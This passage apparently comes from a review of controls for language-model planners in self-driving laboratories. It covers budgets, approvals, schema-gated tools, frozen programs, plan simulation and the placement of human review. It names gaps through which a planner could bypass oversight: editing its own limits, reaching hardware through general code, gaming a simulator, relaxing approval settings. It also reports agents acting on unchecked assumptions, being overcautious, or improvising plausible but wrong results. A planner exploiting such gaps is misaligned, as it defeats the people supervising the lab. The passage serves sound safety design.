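The budget also seems to have affected the planner's strategy. When the planner had enough injections for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and did not reach the best one until the 21st injection, compared with about the seventh under tighter budgets. This happened in a single campaign, so it may not be typical. People who set a generous budget should say in the objective whether they want the best condition quickly or a full survey of the plate.

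### Weak points in the Toronto limits

When the researcher asked for every well, the limit also rose from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. This did no harm, because the researcher was entitled to approve the change and the campaign used only 20 injections. But anyone or anything able to write to that record could have raised the limit in the same way.

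A better design would save each change to the limits as a new version, which a person approves before it takes effect. Only the approval service should be able to write to the part of the database that holds the limits. This restriction is especially important when the planner saves its notes and results in the same database, because the planner already needs permission to write there.

The location of a check matters too. In the Toronto system, the software around the planner enforces the campaign limits and the emergency stop, while the instrument's computer enforces claims, the approved-method list and the limit on queue length. If a fault let a request bypass the software around the planner, the instrument's computer would still refuse an unapproved method, but it might accept an injection beyond the budget. Counting injections on the instrument's computer as well would close this gap.

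Nobody used the emergency stop during the physical campaign, so it remains untested on the real instrument. By design, it blocks only new work and lets an injection already in progress finish. That is reasonable for a seven-minute chromatography run, but not for a heater that is overheating a vial.

The gates also do not cover chemical hazards, which need a separate check.

### Checking a whole plan at once

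The Toronto gates check one submission at a time. This suits a campaign in which each well is separate, but it can miss problems that build up over a preparation with several steps. Suppose the planner asks for three transfers of 900 microlitres into vial 7, which holds 2 millilitres. Each transfer would fit in an empty vial, but the third would make vial 7 overflow.

Strickland and colleagues propose schema-gated orchestration as a remedy for this kind of error in computational research. Their example is a program that loads a dataset, trains a model on some of its columns and then uses the model to design a material. Each step can be valid by itself even if the columns named in the second step do not exist in the dataset. In their proposal, software checks the order of the steps and the information passed between them before the first step starts. If something is missing or inconsistent,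 the planner has to ask the user.

Strickland and colleagues add that the schema must be the only way to run anything. A planner with a carefully typed heating tool can still bypass the schema if it also has a general programming tool that can reach the heater over the network. The researchers call such a system "schema-described" rather than schema-gated.

Strickland and colleagues scored 20 existing software systems for flexible conversation and for strict control over what runs. Only two scored well on both, OpenAI's tool calling and Microsoft's Copilot Studio with Power Automate. Language models assigned the scores in 15 separate sessions. Their scores largely agreed, but that does not show the scores are right, since the models may make the same mistakes. Strickland and colleagues have not yet tested their own design, which they describe for computation, not for laboratory instruments.

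Their approach would restrict a planner to the operations in an approved registry. It also assumes a complete plan exists before anything runs, but in a self-driving laboratory the next step often depends on the last result. In that case, laboratory services can keep a running record of what each vial contains and check every new request against it. They would then refuse the third transfer even if the planner had never written a plan.

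### Fixing the procedure behind a request

A schema controls what the planner can request but not how the laboratory carries it out. Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026) control both in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*. In their design, called typed mediation, each tool follows one researcher's exact procedure, and the model chooses only the tool and its settings.

One of their tools analyses photoluminescence, the light a material gives off after absorbing light. To build it, they asked a doctoral student 30 questions about how she did the analysis by hand. Seven of her answers contradicted their first version. For example, they had set a stricter threshold for a good fit than she used. No one had written these details down, so a model could not have looked them up.

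The arrangement is simple to express mathematically. If D is the data, x the settings that the model chooses and T the tool, the result is

R = T(D, x).

T contains no randomness, so the same data and settings always give the same result, whichever model chose the settings.

Adamidis and colleagues gave the same data and request to their own platform and to three commercial models, four times each. The task was to find the exponent that describes how a sample's brightness grows with the power of the light shining on it. Their platform returned 1.025 every time. GPT-5.5 returned values from 0.899 to 1.000 and changed its method between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned values from 1.001 to 1.025 but usually picked the wrong feature of the spectrum as the main peak. Gemini 3.1 Pro never produced a valid fit.

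The comparison favours the platform because its tool already contained the student's procedure, while the commercial models received only a data file and a short request. The comparison also covers only one dataset. It is good evidence that a fixed procedure removes variation, but weaker evidence about how well the models could have followed the same procedure if given it.

A fixed tool can also be consistently wrong. Another of their tools analyses electron microscope images and takes the magnification as an input. It rejects a request that uses the wrong name for this input, but it could accept a wrong magnification in the correct format and would then give the same wrong answer every time.

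Adamidis and colleagues warn that a model will often respond to an error by looking for another way to finish the task, which may produce a plausible but incorrect result. This is another reason not to give the planner a general programming tool alongside the approved ones.

The platform has been in use for about six months, and eleven researchers work with it. It handles data analysis and does not decide who may use an instrument or when, so a laboratory would still need claims, permissions and budgets. The same idea could also work for physical operations. A heating tool could fix the rate of warming and always check that the lid is closed, leaving the planner to choose only the vial, temperature and time.

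### When the planner writes new controls

Limiting a planner to approved methods and fixed tools works only if people have already built every operation it needs. In *Self-Building Labs*, the planner builds missing operations itself. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and starts from a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and any existing device interfaces. It constructs a digital twin, works out which operations are missing and develops them in simulation. With a user's approval, it then refines them by trial and error on real equipment.

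In the main demonstration, the system made cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light. It wrote a new control interface for a robot arm, filled 96 wells with a pipetting robot, and had the arm carry the plate to a sealer and then to an optical reader. Bai and colleagues report that researchers set the goals and approved the plans.

When the planner writes a new program, which cannot already be on an approved-method list, the laboratory can approve the finished program and prevent any later change. For the pipetting step, the planner wrote a program of 236 commands and tested it in a simulator. The system then recorded the program's hash, a short code that changes if any character in the file changes. A gateway in front of the robot rejected any program with a different hash. The system also checked the robot's state before each command and confirmed afterwards that nothing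 was still moving.

The hash ensures that the program that runs is the one that passed review. It offers no protection if the reviewer missed a mistake, or if the planner can register a new hash without a person's approval.

Robot movements are harder to freeze in this way because the arm has to adjust to what its sensors detect. One task was to open the drawer of a chromatography instrument designed for people to load by hand. The planner first used magnets on the gripper, but these came loose before the drawer was fully open. It then switched to hooking one finger behind the front panel.

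Once a movement worked, the planner turned it into a script that could run without the language model and return control to the model if conditions changed. A person can then review and approve the script before it joins the list of permitted operations. After that, the planner can request it like any other method.

Software permissions may not stop a robot arm from operating an instrument. The instrument's computer can require an account and a claim, but an arm that can open drawers and press buttons may need neither. Permission to use an arm therefore needs to specify where it may reach and what it may touch.

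Bai and colleagues use several controls outside the planner. A central service checks the planner's authorisation and records its claims on devices. The claim on the arm expires after 30 seconds unless it is renewed. The arm's controller checks the claim every tenth of a second and stops the arm if the claim is gone. By default, the controller also limits each joint to 90 degrees per second.

The planner checks for collisions in the digital twin before the arm moves, and the controller does not check for them during the movement. The planner's check cannot account for a box that someone puts down afterward, and the force sensors can stop the arm only after it touches the box.

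The system also includes a "safety agent", which looks for dangerous situations in the digital twin and generates limits that physical commands must stay within. It may find hazards that engineers have missed. But since language models write both the controls and their limits, a person should approve any new limit, and the models should not be able to loosen basic ones such as the maximum speed.

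During development, the agents sometimes acted on assumptions they should have checked with a person, and at other times were too cautious to make progress. Some devices failed without returning an error, so the planner could not detect the failure. On a separate flow-chemistry platform, an operator had to help find how far a needle should descend into a vial because camera images did not show the depth. The quantum-dot study was a single complete experiment, so it shows that this way of working is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

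*JARVIS* (2026) describes a related system for electronics, where an agent writes programs for machines that build and test circuit boards. A software layer logs every attempt and enforces the safety limits in code. This layer also stores the programs that operate the machines, so a laboratory copying this design should let the agent add programs but not edit the limits.

### Permissions in the Model Hardware Standard

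Instruments from different makers often have incompatible interfaces, so a laboratory may have to rebuild these controls for each one. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common way for AI agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment. It began as a collaboration with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biology research centre in the United States.

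Under MHS, each device has a driver, a program that translates between the device and a computer. The driver accepts simple commands such as "read", to get a temperature, and "write", to set one. Users describe the device in ordinary language, and the driver turns the description into a reference file for the agent, listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a manufacturer that limits the speeds and angles an AI may use when it moves a heavy robot arm.

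These limits concern what a device can do, whoever makes the request. Anthropic's announcement does not describe user permissions, an approval step, instrument claims or budgets. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) discussed permissions and monitoring when the preview opened. For now, a laboratory that uses MHS should expect to provide these controls itself.

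Separating "read" from "write" commands makes it easier to decide what the planner may do. A laboratory could let the planner read from every device directly but send each "write" command through laboratory services. It would also have to watch for commands inside scripts, because MHS lets an agent combine many of them in a file that runs without further input from the model. Approving only the script's launch would leave those commands unchecked.

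Since the descriptions are in ordinary language, the laboratory should test that the driver enforces the limits they state. For example, someone could empty the heater, set a temperature slightly above its limit and confirm that the driver rejects the request.

Device limits alone will not catch a planner that misunderstands what is happening. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. At Genentech, researchers had to explain to Claude that errors caused by foam in protein samples were physical failures, not software bugs. A planner that makes this mistake may keep requesting the same transfer. Each request is within the device's limits, so only a budget or a check for repeated commands would stop it.

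## Checking a plan before it runs

Budgets and device limits cap the harm a bad plan can do, but finding the fault before the plan runs is less wasteful. A laboratory can put each plan through five checks: format and units, stock and equipment, chemical hazards, a simulated run, and final authorisation.

The checks run in order of how much time and data they need, starting with the least. Software can check a unit in well under a second, while a detailed simulation of a reaction needs measured data and may take much longer. If the planner changes the plan after a failed check, the new version should start again from the first check, since a change that fixes one problem can create another.

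### Format and units

A format check tests every step of the plan against the schema. It can reject a step that adds 200 millilitres to a 2-millilitre vial, but it misses any wrong quantity that the schema allows.

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States that uses language models to turn ordinary descriptions of experiments into procedures for a large pipetting robot. One experiment called for ethylene carbonate, supplied as a 1% solution in another solvent. To reach 0.2% in a 500-microlitre sample, the robot has to dispense 100 microlitres of the solution, which contains 1 microlitre of ethylene carbonate. Models without extended reasoning treated the solution as pure ethylene carbonate and so requested only 1 microlitre of it, which would leave the sample a hundred times too weak. Checking that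 the unit is correct and that the volume fits in the vial would not catch this error.

The calculation tools had a similar gap. One of them works out a solution's concentration from its name. When an agent entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", the tool accepted the name and returned the wrong concentration.

In AutoLabs, the models write the procedure in a simple notation, and mostly conventional code translates it into the robot's own file format. In the final version, the instrument's software loaded every file for four of the five test experiments and occasionally had trouble with the fifth. Loading a file checks only its format. The prompt states limits on things such as vial sizes, but no schema enforces them, and Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee compliance.

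### Twenty versions of AutoLabs

In AutoLabs, a supervising agent assigns work to other agents that clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials and add steps such as heating. Another agent checks the finished procedure, because the models tended to forget prompt instructions during long conversations.

This agent can check a procedure in two ways. In a guided self-check, the model goes through seven questions one at a time, each aimed at a mistake the developers had often seen. The questions cover unnecessary steps, units, waiting times, plates, solvents, transfers and the form of each addition. In an unguided self-check, the model receives the prompt, the whole conversation and the procedure, and looks for mistakes of any kind. It can revise the procedure up to five times.

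Panapitiya and colleagues compared 20 configurations, which used one agent or several and ran on GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini, or a mixture of the two. Some had calculation tools, and self-checks were guided, unguided or absent. Each configuration ran ten times on each of five experiments, for 1,000 runs in all. Nobody helped during these runs, and if a model asked a question, an automatic reply told it to use its own judgement.

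The experiments ranged from eight calibration samples to a timed synthesis using two plates. Each result received two scores for how closely it matched an expert's procedure. The F1 score measures how well the steps match, with 1 for a perfect match. The other is the typical error in the amount of each chemical in each vial, as a fraction of the range of correct amounts.

The choice of model mattered most. Reasoning models reduced the error in amounts by 75% for single agents and 83% for groups of agents. The best overall configuration combined several reasoning agents with tools and guided checks, and had an average error in amounts of about 0.03.

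Guided self-checks improved the match between steps. Unguided self-checks worsened it, mainly because the checker split the addition of water into several steps, but they reduced the error in amounts by 37% for a single agent without reasoning and by more than half for the other types. Part of this reduction may not be due to checking, because the unguided checker was always a reasoning model, even when the agents it checked were not, and the configurations with self-checks also had calculation tools that the simplest ones lacked.

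An average error of 0.03 can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose a procedure specifies 100 amounts ranging from 0 to 1,000 microlitres, and 99 of them are exactly right. If the last is wrong by 300 microlitres, the score is still 0.03. The F1 score has a similar weakness, because a missing cooling step lowers it no more than any other missing step.

The models sometimes left out cooling steps. They omitted about half of the steps that set a temperature when the description did not explicitly ask for cooling to 25 °C after heating, and almost none when it did. Writing a fuller request may therefore be the easiest improvement.

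Retrieval, which means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model, had mixed results. When Panapitiya and colleagues supplied validated procedures from three similar experiments, the average F1 score rose by 0.044 in a configuration without tools or self-checks. In one with tools and guided checks, it fell by 0.024 and the error in amounts rose by 0.028. An old procedure can supply a forgotten step, but it can also introduce a quantity or instruction that doesn't belong in the new plan.

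Human help was also uneven. When three data scientists and software engineers answered the models' questions, the results were worse than with the automatic reply on the simple and moderately difficult experiments. An engineer who knew the robot well improved most results but overlooked missing stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plate. In the experiment with the misplaced caps, the robot was to heat mixtures containing methanol to 80 °C. Pure methanol boils at about 65 °C, so a missing cap could let flammable vapour escape.

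All five of the engineer's procedures ran in the instrument's simulation mode, in which the arms do not move. Only two, the calibration samples and a set of electrolyte solutions, also ran physically. The other three were syntheses, so AutoLabs provides no physical evidence about plans in which a reaction could overheat.

### Why a planner's own check proves little

Self-checks removed errors from AutoLabs and are worth having, but passing them is weak evidence that a plan is safe. The unguided checker, for example, reads the same conversation as the planner, including any ambiguous answer that misled the planner. The reasoning agents also kept adding water in several steps, despite instructions against this in both the prompt and the self-checks.

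Suppose a planner gets 10 of every 100 plans wrong and a checker catches 90% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, one of the 10 bad plans gets through. But if half of the planner's errors come from a misreading that the checker shares, the checker misses all five of those and about one in ten of the other five, so five or six bad plans get through instead of the one the laboratory expected.

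None of the seven guided questions is specifically about hazards, though one is about whether the solvent suits the reaction. Panapitiya and colleagues also did not test the checks by planting dangerous steps in the procedures and counting how many were found. Such a test takes few resources because the laboratory never has to run the plans. It should also include harmless plans, because a checker that rejects everything would catch every dangerous step.

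If a procedure is still changing in the fifth round, the last one allowed, the software should send it to a person instead of treating it as approved.

### Stock and equipment

The next check compares the plan with what the laboratory has. Preparing and heating a mixture in vial 7 requires enough reagent in the stock bottle, a clean pipette tip, a free heater and a way to move the vial to the heater.

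*UniLabOS* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DP Technology and several research institutions, describes a laboratory operating system with two maps of the laboratory. The first records what contains what, from the room down to the sample. The second records the routes along which material can travel, such as a tube between two vessels or the reach of a robot arm. Software with the second map can reject a plan to pump liquid from a bottle to a reactor if no tube connects them, even if they stand on the same bench.

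UniLabOS has five basic operations: create, read, update, transfer and delete (CRUTD). It adds transfer to the four standard database operations because moving a vial involves more than editing its record. The software treats the record change and the confirmation of the physical movement as one transaction, so a failed movement does not leave the database showing the vial in its new position.

The developers have run UniLabOS in four real settings: a pipetting workstation, an organic synthesis platform, a distributed facility for making electrolytes, and a computation-heavy closed-loop system. These deployments are good evidence that it can coordinate varied instruments, but much weaker evidence of how many faulty plans it would stop.

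Factories have a similar problem on a larger scale, but they already have piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show and label every vessel, pipe, valve and sensor in a plant. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) notes that language models often lack knowledge of a particular plant and that engineering documents can supply it. Giving a model the diagram may improve its proposals, and conventional software can also use the diagram to reject faulty ones.

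*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) takes this second approach. The language model only observes the plant and proposes actions, while conventional software verifies and executes them. The software follows the connections in the diagram and checks whether the named device exists, whether it can be operated (a valve can, but a thermometer can't), whether the action fits the position the device takes when it fails, and what the action would affect downstream. It also has a list of forbidden actions for each scenario.

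Schall tested the checks on 43 deliberately written proposals, and they caught every fault they were designed to catch. In another 50 runs, language models proposed unsafe actions 10% to 70% of the time, depending on the scenario, and the software caught every invalid proposal in the categories it covered. All five scenarios were synthetic. The results show that the rules work as written, but someone still has to think of every rule. Catching every fault also does not show how often the software would block a safe action.

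A laboratory that pumps liquids through fixed tubing could use the same method with a much smaller diagram. But the diagram has to match the tubing. If someone moves a tube without updating the diagram, the software will approve a route that no longer exists.

### Chemical hazards

A plan can use only reagents and instruments that are available and still mix two incompatible substances. A conventional hazard check looks up whether the substances in each vessel are dangerous together or above a certain temperature. This catches known combinations, but it can miss a substance that is not in its tables or a product that forms during the reaction. A table of incompatible pairs also does not show whether a reaction will produce heat faster than the heat can escape.

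A language model could search more widely and find, for example, a report of an accident with a related compound. Liu and colleagues' Toronto gates do not assess chemical hazards, but the team names El Agente Seguro as a possible addition. El Agente Seguro is an AI agent for assessing chemical hazards, presented on the preprint server ChemRxiv in June 2026.

Any agent of this kind would need its own trial, because Sun and colleagues conclude from their camera-based tests that current models have significant trouble interpreting complex laboratory risks. A cautious arrangement would let the agent block a plan or send it to a chemist, but not approve one that a fixed rule has rejected, so its mistakes would delay work without weakening the fixed rules.

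Screening for prohibited substances is a separate task, because the danger may come from what someone later does with the product. ChemCrow compares requests with lists of controlled chemicals before planning a synthesis. An unlisted substance may still be harmful, so unfamiliar or sensitive work should go to a qualified person. The planner should not be able to edit the list or overrule a match. Biology laboratories need similar screening when they make DNA, and Google researchers plan to have their laboratory software flag such work for a specialised screening service.

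### Running the plan in simulation

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, software that checks an agent's protocol before a robot runs it. The team built VERID and has used it with a real pipetting robot. VERID keeps a digital twin of the robot's workspace, including the contents of each well and the position of each pipette tip. The agent submits its protocol in blocks, and VERID runs each one on a copy of the twin's current state, skipping through waiting periods. The robot receives the block only if the simulated run succeeds.

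The simulator tracks volumes, tips, positions and elapsed time. It can catch attempts to pipette through a closed lid, draw liquid from an empty well, overfill a container or use more tips than remain. It starts from the current state, which gives it an advantage over a simulator that assumes full bottles and a clean plate.

In one experiment, the agent, running on a preview version of Gemini 4 Argon, tried to lower eight tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the row of tips was at least 72.0 millimetres long and the trough only 71.2. The agent then planned to mix with seven tips, and the simulator accepted the new plan.

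The accepted plan had a subtler fault. Mixing coated the inside of seven of the eight tips with concentrated dye, which later washed into the samples and added about 41% to the intended amount. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the correct amount, so it looked like the faulty one. The agent found the cause when it left a tip at the other end of the row dry and the apparent fault moved to that tip. The simulator could not have predicted this because it does not model liquid clinging to a tip.

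It also missed a problem in a series of 11 dilutions, each of which should have halved the concentration. The tips were touching the bottom of the wells, so dense dye stayed there, and for three of the four dyes each step diluted the liquid by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.45 throughout, the final sample would be about 60 times weaker than the first, instead of the planned 2,048 times. A person found the cause from video of the wells. After the agent raised the tips and changed the mixing, the average factor was between 1.92 and 1.99.

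Delley and colleagues intend agents to use such a simulator to improve their plans without wasting reagents. But an agent that keeps revising its plan may eventually find a version that passes only because the simulator leaves something out. Recording the rejected versions would let a reviewer see how the plan changed before it passed.

VERID also includes rules against hazardous combinations of chemicals. All the experiments used food dyes and water, so they did not test those rules. The simulator does not track reaction heat.

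### How a wrong heat value defeats the twin

Predicting heat requires a thermal model, and the simplest one takes a single line. If a reaction releases heat Q into a liquid of mass m and specific heat capacity c, and none of the heat escapes, the temperature rises by

ΔT = Q / (m × c).

For example, a reactor might hold 0.5 kg of liquid with a specific heat capacity of 2 kJ/(kg K), and the reaction might release 50 kJ. If the planner adds all the reagent at once and it reacts immediately, the liquid warms by 50 / (0.5 × 2) = 50 K. Starting at 40 °C, it reaches 90 °C and exceeds an 80 °C limit.

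If the reactor receives the same reagent evenly over 30 minutes, the reaction releases 50,000 joules in 1,800 seconds, or about 28 watts. A cooling system that can remove 40 watts keeps the liquid at 40 °C. A simulation with the right numbers would therefore reject the first plan and accept the second.

Now suppose the source gives the heat as 12 kilocalories, which is about 50 kJ, but someone enters it in the twin as 12 kJ. The twin predicts a rise of 12 K and a peak of 52 °C, so the plan to add everything at once passes the check. The real reactor reaches 90 °C. Rerunning the simulation gives the same wrong prediction, and so does having a second planner check the plan with the same twin.

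The two plans differ greatly in how much error they can tolerate:

| Heat the reaction really releases | Peak if added at once | Peak if added over 30 minutes with 40 W of cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 kJ | 52 °C | 40 °C |
| 50 kJ | 90 °C | 40 °C |
| 100 kJ | 140 °C | 68 °C |
| 120 kJ | 160 °C | 88 °C |

Adding everything at once exceeds the limit if the true heat is above 40 kJ. Adding it slowly over 30 minutes raises that threshold to 112 kJ, because the cooling can remove 72 kJ in that time. A laboratory that is unsure of the heat can repeat the simulation with double the expected value and reject any plan that fails.

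These figures apply if the liquid does not boil or decompose and each portion reacts as it arrives. If the stirrer is off, unreacted reagent may collect in one part of the reactor. In the worst case, it all reacts at once at the end, and the 50 kJ reaction still reaches 90 °C. The stirring commands that the AutoLabs expert overlooked could matter a great deal in a reaction like this, and a twin that simulates perfect mixing would not reveal the omission.

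### Constraints and transactions in Safe-SDL

The 80 °C limit is part of the reactor's operational design domain. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, expresses the whole domain as a set of constraints that software can test:

C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0, for i = 1, …, m}.

Here x is the state of the laboratory, including temperatures, pressures, positions, stock and progress through the procedure. Each function cᵢ is one rule, and the laboratory is inside its domain only when every function is zero or less. For the reactor, one rule is c₁ = T − 80, which is positive above 80 °C. A rule against combining two chemicals can equal 1 if both are in the same vessel and 0 otherwise.

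Writing the domain this way forces people to define safe conditions exactly. It does not reveal missing rules, and software can test a rule only if it has data on the relevant part of x. For example, a pressure constraint is of little use in a reactor without a pressure sensor.

A system can satisfy every constraint and still be about to break one. For example, a reactor at 70 °C may be within its temperature limit but contain enough unreacted material to heat it past that limit, to 90 °C. *Safe-SDL* therefore defines a safe region of states from which the controls can still keep the system within its limits. It proposes using control barrier functions, which correct commands during a run, to keep the system in that region.

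The framework puts each physical operation through a transaction with six phases:

1. **Create:** the planner requests a change, and the software logs it.
2. **Read:** the software reserves the equipment and records the current state from the sensors.
3. **Undergo:** the digital twin simulates the change, including the conditions on the way to the final state.
4. **Test:** the software compares the simulated run with the constraints.
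5. **Do:** the equipment carries out the change, and the software aborts it if the readings depart significantly from the prediction.
6. **Confirm:** the software checks that the result matches the request and releases the equipment.

If the test or the execution fails, the software aborts the transaction and rolls it back. The idea comes from databases, where a rollback restores the earlier record exactly. A laboratory can cancel a reservation, but it cannot take a reagent back out of a mixture. A failure during the fifth phase therefore needs a planned safe response, such as stopping the addition and continuing to cool.

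*Safe-SDL* also calls this protocol CRUTD, from the first letters of the first five phases, although in UniLabOS the letters stand for create, read, update, transfer and delete. UniLabOS includes verified transfers and can simulate commands before sending them, to check for collisions, impossible movements and violations of the protocol. Its use on real equipment supports those parts of the design, but doesn't show that anyone has tested the whole six-phase protocol.

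*Safe-SDL* bases its case for the framework on existing systems, control theory and the poor results of language models on safety benchmarks. The paper defines useful measures, such as how often the safeguards wrongly flag a safe operation, but reports no values for them. It also doesn't report what share of unsafe commands the framework stopped.

Its most striking example is a thermal runaway, in which a reaction heats itself faster than the equipment can cool it. A planner issues a command to inject all of a catalyst at once, and the software rejects it because the digital twin predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C. The planner's next plan adds the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. This plan passes the check and runs safely.

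*Safe-SDL* calls this a "documented intervention" on the UniLabOS platform, but gives no date, place, reaction or instrument log. The paper's disclosure statement says that the authors used AI image tools to make conceptual diagrams and workflow illustrations, and its version note defers empirical deployment results to future versions. Without a record that others can examine, the case is best read as an illustration of how the checks should work, not as evidence that they prevented harm, although the dosing calculation shows that the chemistry is plausible.

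For new reactions, *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions about heat until experiments provide better data. It also recommends comparing the twin's predictions with measurements and restricting operation when they disagree. A small trial with a thermometer could show that the 12 kJ figure is wrong before anyone runs the full reaction.

### Final authorisation

The last check determines whether this exact plan may start now. It catches missing permissions, edits made since the simulation, and equipment that is no longer available. It does not recheck the chemistry, so a wrong heat value that passed the simulation will pass here too.

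The main difficulty is that the lab can change between the check and the run. A plan may pass every check at six in the evening and reach the front of the queue at two in the morning, after a colleague has used most of the reagent. VERID therefore repeats the simulation against the latest state of the twin when the agent asks to start. In supervised runs, the operator's approval applies only to the script that passed, so the agent cannot substitute another. UniLabOS checks that the devices are free just before it sends them a job.

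The authorisation should name both the plan and the approved version of the campaign limits. It would then fail if the limits were changed without approval, as happened in Toronto.

People also need a way to withdraw authorisation after the plan has left the planner. In UniLabOS, a computer on the local network keeps running queued tasks when the connection to the cloud fails. This protects an experiment from a network fault, but a cancellation sent through the cloud might not arrive, so the laboratory needs a way to cancel the queue locally.

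## Placing human review where it can work

Final authorisation has to come from a person. A laboratory can ask for that person's approval before every action, before every plan, once per campaign, or only when something goes wrong. Frequent approvals give people more chances to stop a mistake, but they also use up attention. An experiment that runs for days will also often need a decision when nobody is there to make it.

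The table compares the four options for a planner that heats vials and measures the products. The times are rough estimates, not measurements.

| A person approves | What the reviewer sees | Time for one decision | Errors that tend to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every action** | One request, such as heating vial 7 to 60 °C for an hour | Seconds | Steps that are harmless one by one but dangerous together |
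| **Every plan** | All the steps, amounts and code before anything runs | Minutes to an hour | Mistakes buried in a long procedure, and changes in the laboratory after the approval |
| **Every campaign** | The objective, methods, samples and budget, but not the individual experiments | Minutes to hours, once | Poor choices within the limits, or an objective that the planner misunderstood |
| **Exceptions only** | An alarm, recent readings and perhaps a camera image | Minutes, plus the time it takes to reach someone | Anything that does not set off the alarm |

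### Approving every action

The Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago, uses language-model agents on several of its instruments. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on that experience in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* and recommend that an operator confirm any action that changes an instrument's state or cannot be undone. Requiring confirmation suits work where a single mistake can have serious consequences and someone is already at the controls, such as the first trials of a new instrument.

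The number of confirmations depends on what counts as one action. To take an image, an agent could move the motors, open the shutter and read the detector in three separate calls. Du and colleagues advise developers to combine such calls into one tool that acquires an image at a given location, mainly because agents handle a few high-level tools more reliably. Combining calls also makes review easier, since an operator can more easily judge whether a location is worth imaging than whether a motor position is correct.

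At the Advanced Photon Source, the request for confirmation has to come from the harness, the software that runs around the language model. BAIT MCP, the program that passes the agent's commands to the instruments, deliberately has no approval step. Du and colleagues argue that separate approval steps in every such program would be inconsistent and hard for the operator to see. They also warn that if a harness lacks the confirmation step, the hardware will move without review. A laboratory could therefore lose its approvals just by switching harnesses. To prevent this, the harness could still ask for confirmation, while laboratory services reject any request without a record of the answer.

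A reviewer who approves actions one at a time may also miss the harm they add up to. *Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes users who divide a harmful task into innocuous parts and give each one to an agent separately.

Long automated runs make this kind of review impractical anyway. If each approval took ten seconds, approving every hardware operation in AutoDNA's longest demonstration would take almost 32 hours.

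### Approving every plan

*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* recommends that people who understand the experiment approve all plans and executable code, and that the system then block any changes to them. The reviewers should consider the hazards of the materials and how the laboratory would detect and contain a spill, shut down safely, and dispose of the waste. For biological work, they should also check the sequences and strains.

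Part of the reasoning is legal. No legal system holds a machine liable for damage, so the review calls for a person to be accountable for each autonomous experiment. That person can hardly be accountable without having had the chance to read the procedure.

Many chemists can't read robot code well enough to find mistakes. The review therefore recommends that developers provide visual symbols and short summaries in plain language. But if the planner writes the summary, it may describe the intended procedure instead of what the code does. For example, the summary could list 60 minutes of heating when the code specifies 60 seconds. Conventional software should produce the summary from the code, so that the reviewer sees the 60 seconds.

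The rule against later changes works well for a fixed procedure but is harder to apply when each result determines the next experiment, because taken literally it would require a new approval after every result. The same review classes most current self-driving laboratories as systems that need people only for anomalies, which leaves little room for approvals that frequent. A workable compromise is to approve the code for each method once, along with the range of settings the planner may use, and to require a new approval for anything outside that range.

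### Osprey in an accelerator control room

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes plan approval in daily operation. Osprey is a software framework for language-model agents that operators use in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, an accelerator facility in Berkeley. The facility supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. Its hazards differ from those of a chemistry laboratory, but its operators also have to decide which of an agent's proposals may reach the equipment.

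Osprey writes a complete plan before it uses any tool. An operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps, and the software saves its state while it waits. Analyses that only read data run without side effects. A person must approve anything that writes to the control system. The code that communicates with the machine runs in an isolated environment called a container.

In one demonstration, a user asked how the size of the electron beam changes as the gap between sets of magnets widens and narrows. The agent had to find the range of gaps used over the previous three days and move the magnets through 30 positions in each direction. At each position, it had to wait five seconds and then take five measurements in one second. It wrote the script, ran it and plotted the results. Hellert and colleagues estimate that an expert would normally need several hours to prepare and complete this.

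The sweep involves about 60 settings, one every six seconds plus the time for the magnets to move. An operator could not usefully judge each movement at that speed. Review works better before the script starts, when the operator can check the range of gaps, the waiting time and what the script would do if the beam became unstable.

Hellert and colleagues' deployment shows that plan approval can fit into the work of a real control room, but they give no figures for how long operators spend on a plan or how many bad plans they catch.

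Users can also change the approval settings while Osprey is running by typing a short command, which is convenient when an operator wants closer control of a delicate task. A laboratory that copies this feature should make sure the planner can't issue the command, and record who relaxed the settings and when.

### Approving a campaign once

The Toronto campaign used 20 injections, so it would have needed 20 sign-offs if a person reviewed every action, or one approval if a person reviewed the campaign as a whole. At a minute each, the 20 sign-offs would have taken only 20 minutes.

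The decisions would have come one at a time. During the campaign's longest unattended stretch, the planner submitted a well every 39 minutes on average, so someone would have had to stay available for more than eight hours to make 13 short decisions. Otherwise, the instrument would have finished the injections already in its queue and then sat idle. Liu and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but these consequences follow from how such a gate works.

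The extra sign-offs would also have prevented little harm. The wells and the method were already fixed, so a reviewer could have changed only the order and the repeats. Individual approvals would be more useful if the planner were mixing new reagents.

Getting the objective right is especially important when a campaign is approved only once. In the Toronto system, the planner turns the researcher's message into the objective on the approval card. If the card had said "find the most complete reaction" instead of "find the most dye", the planner could have pursued the wrong chemistry for 20 injections without breaking any limits, because the two aims pointed to different oxidants on this plate. Showing the researcher's message next to the planner's wording would make this kind of mistake easier to notice.

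### Calling people only for exceptions

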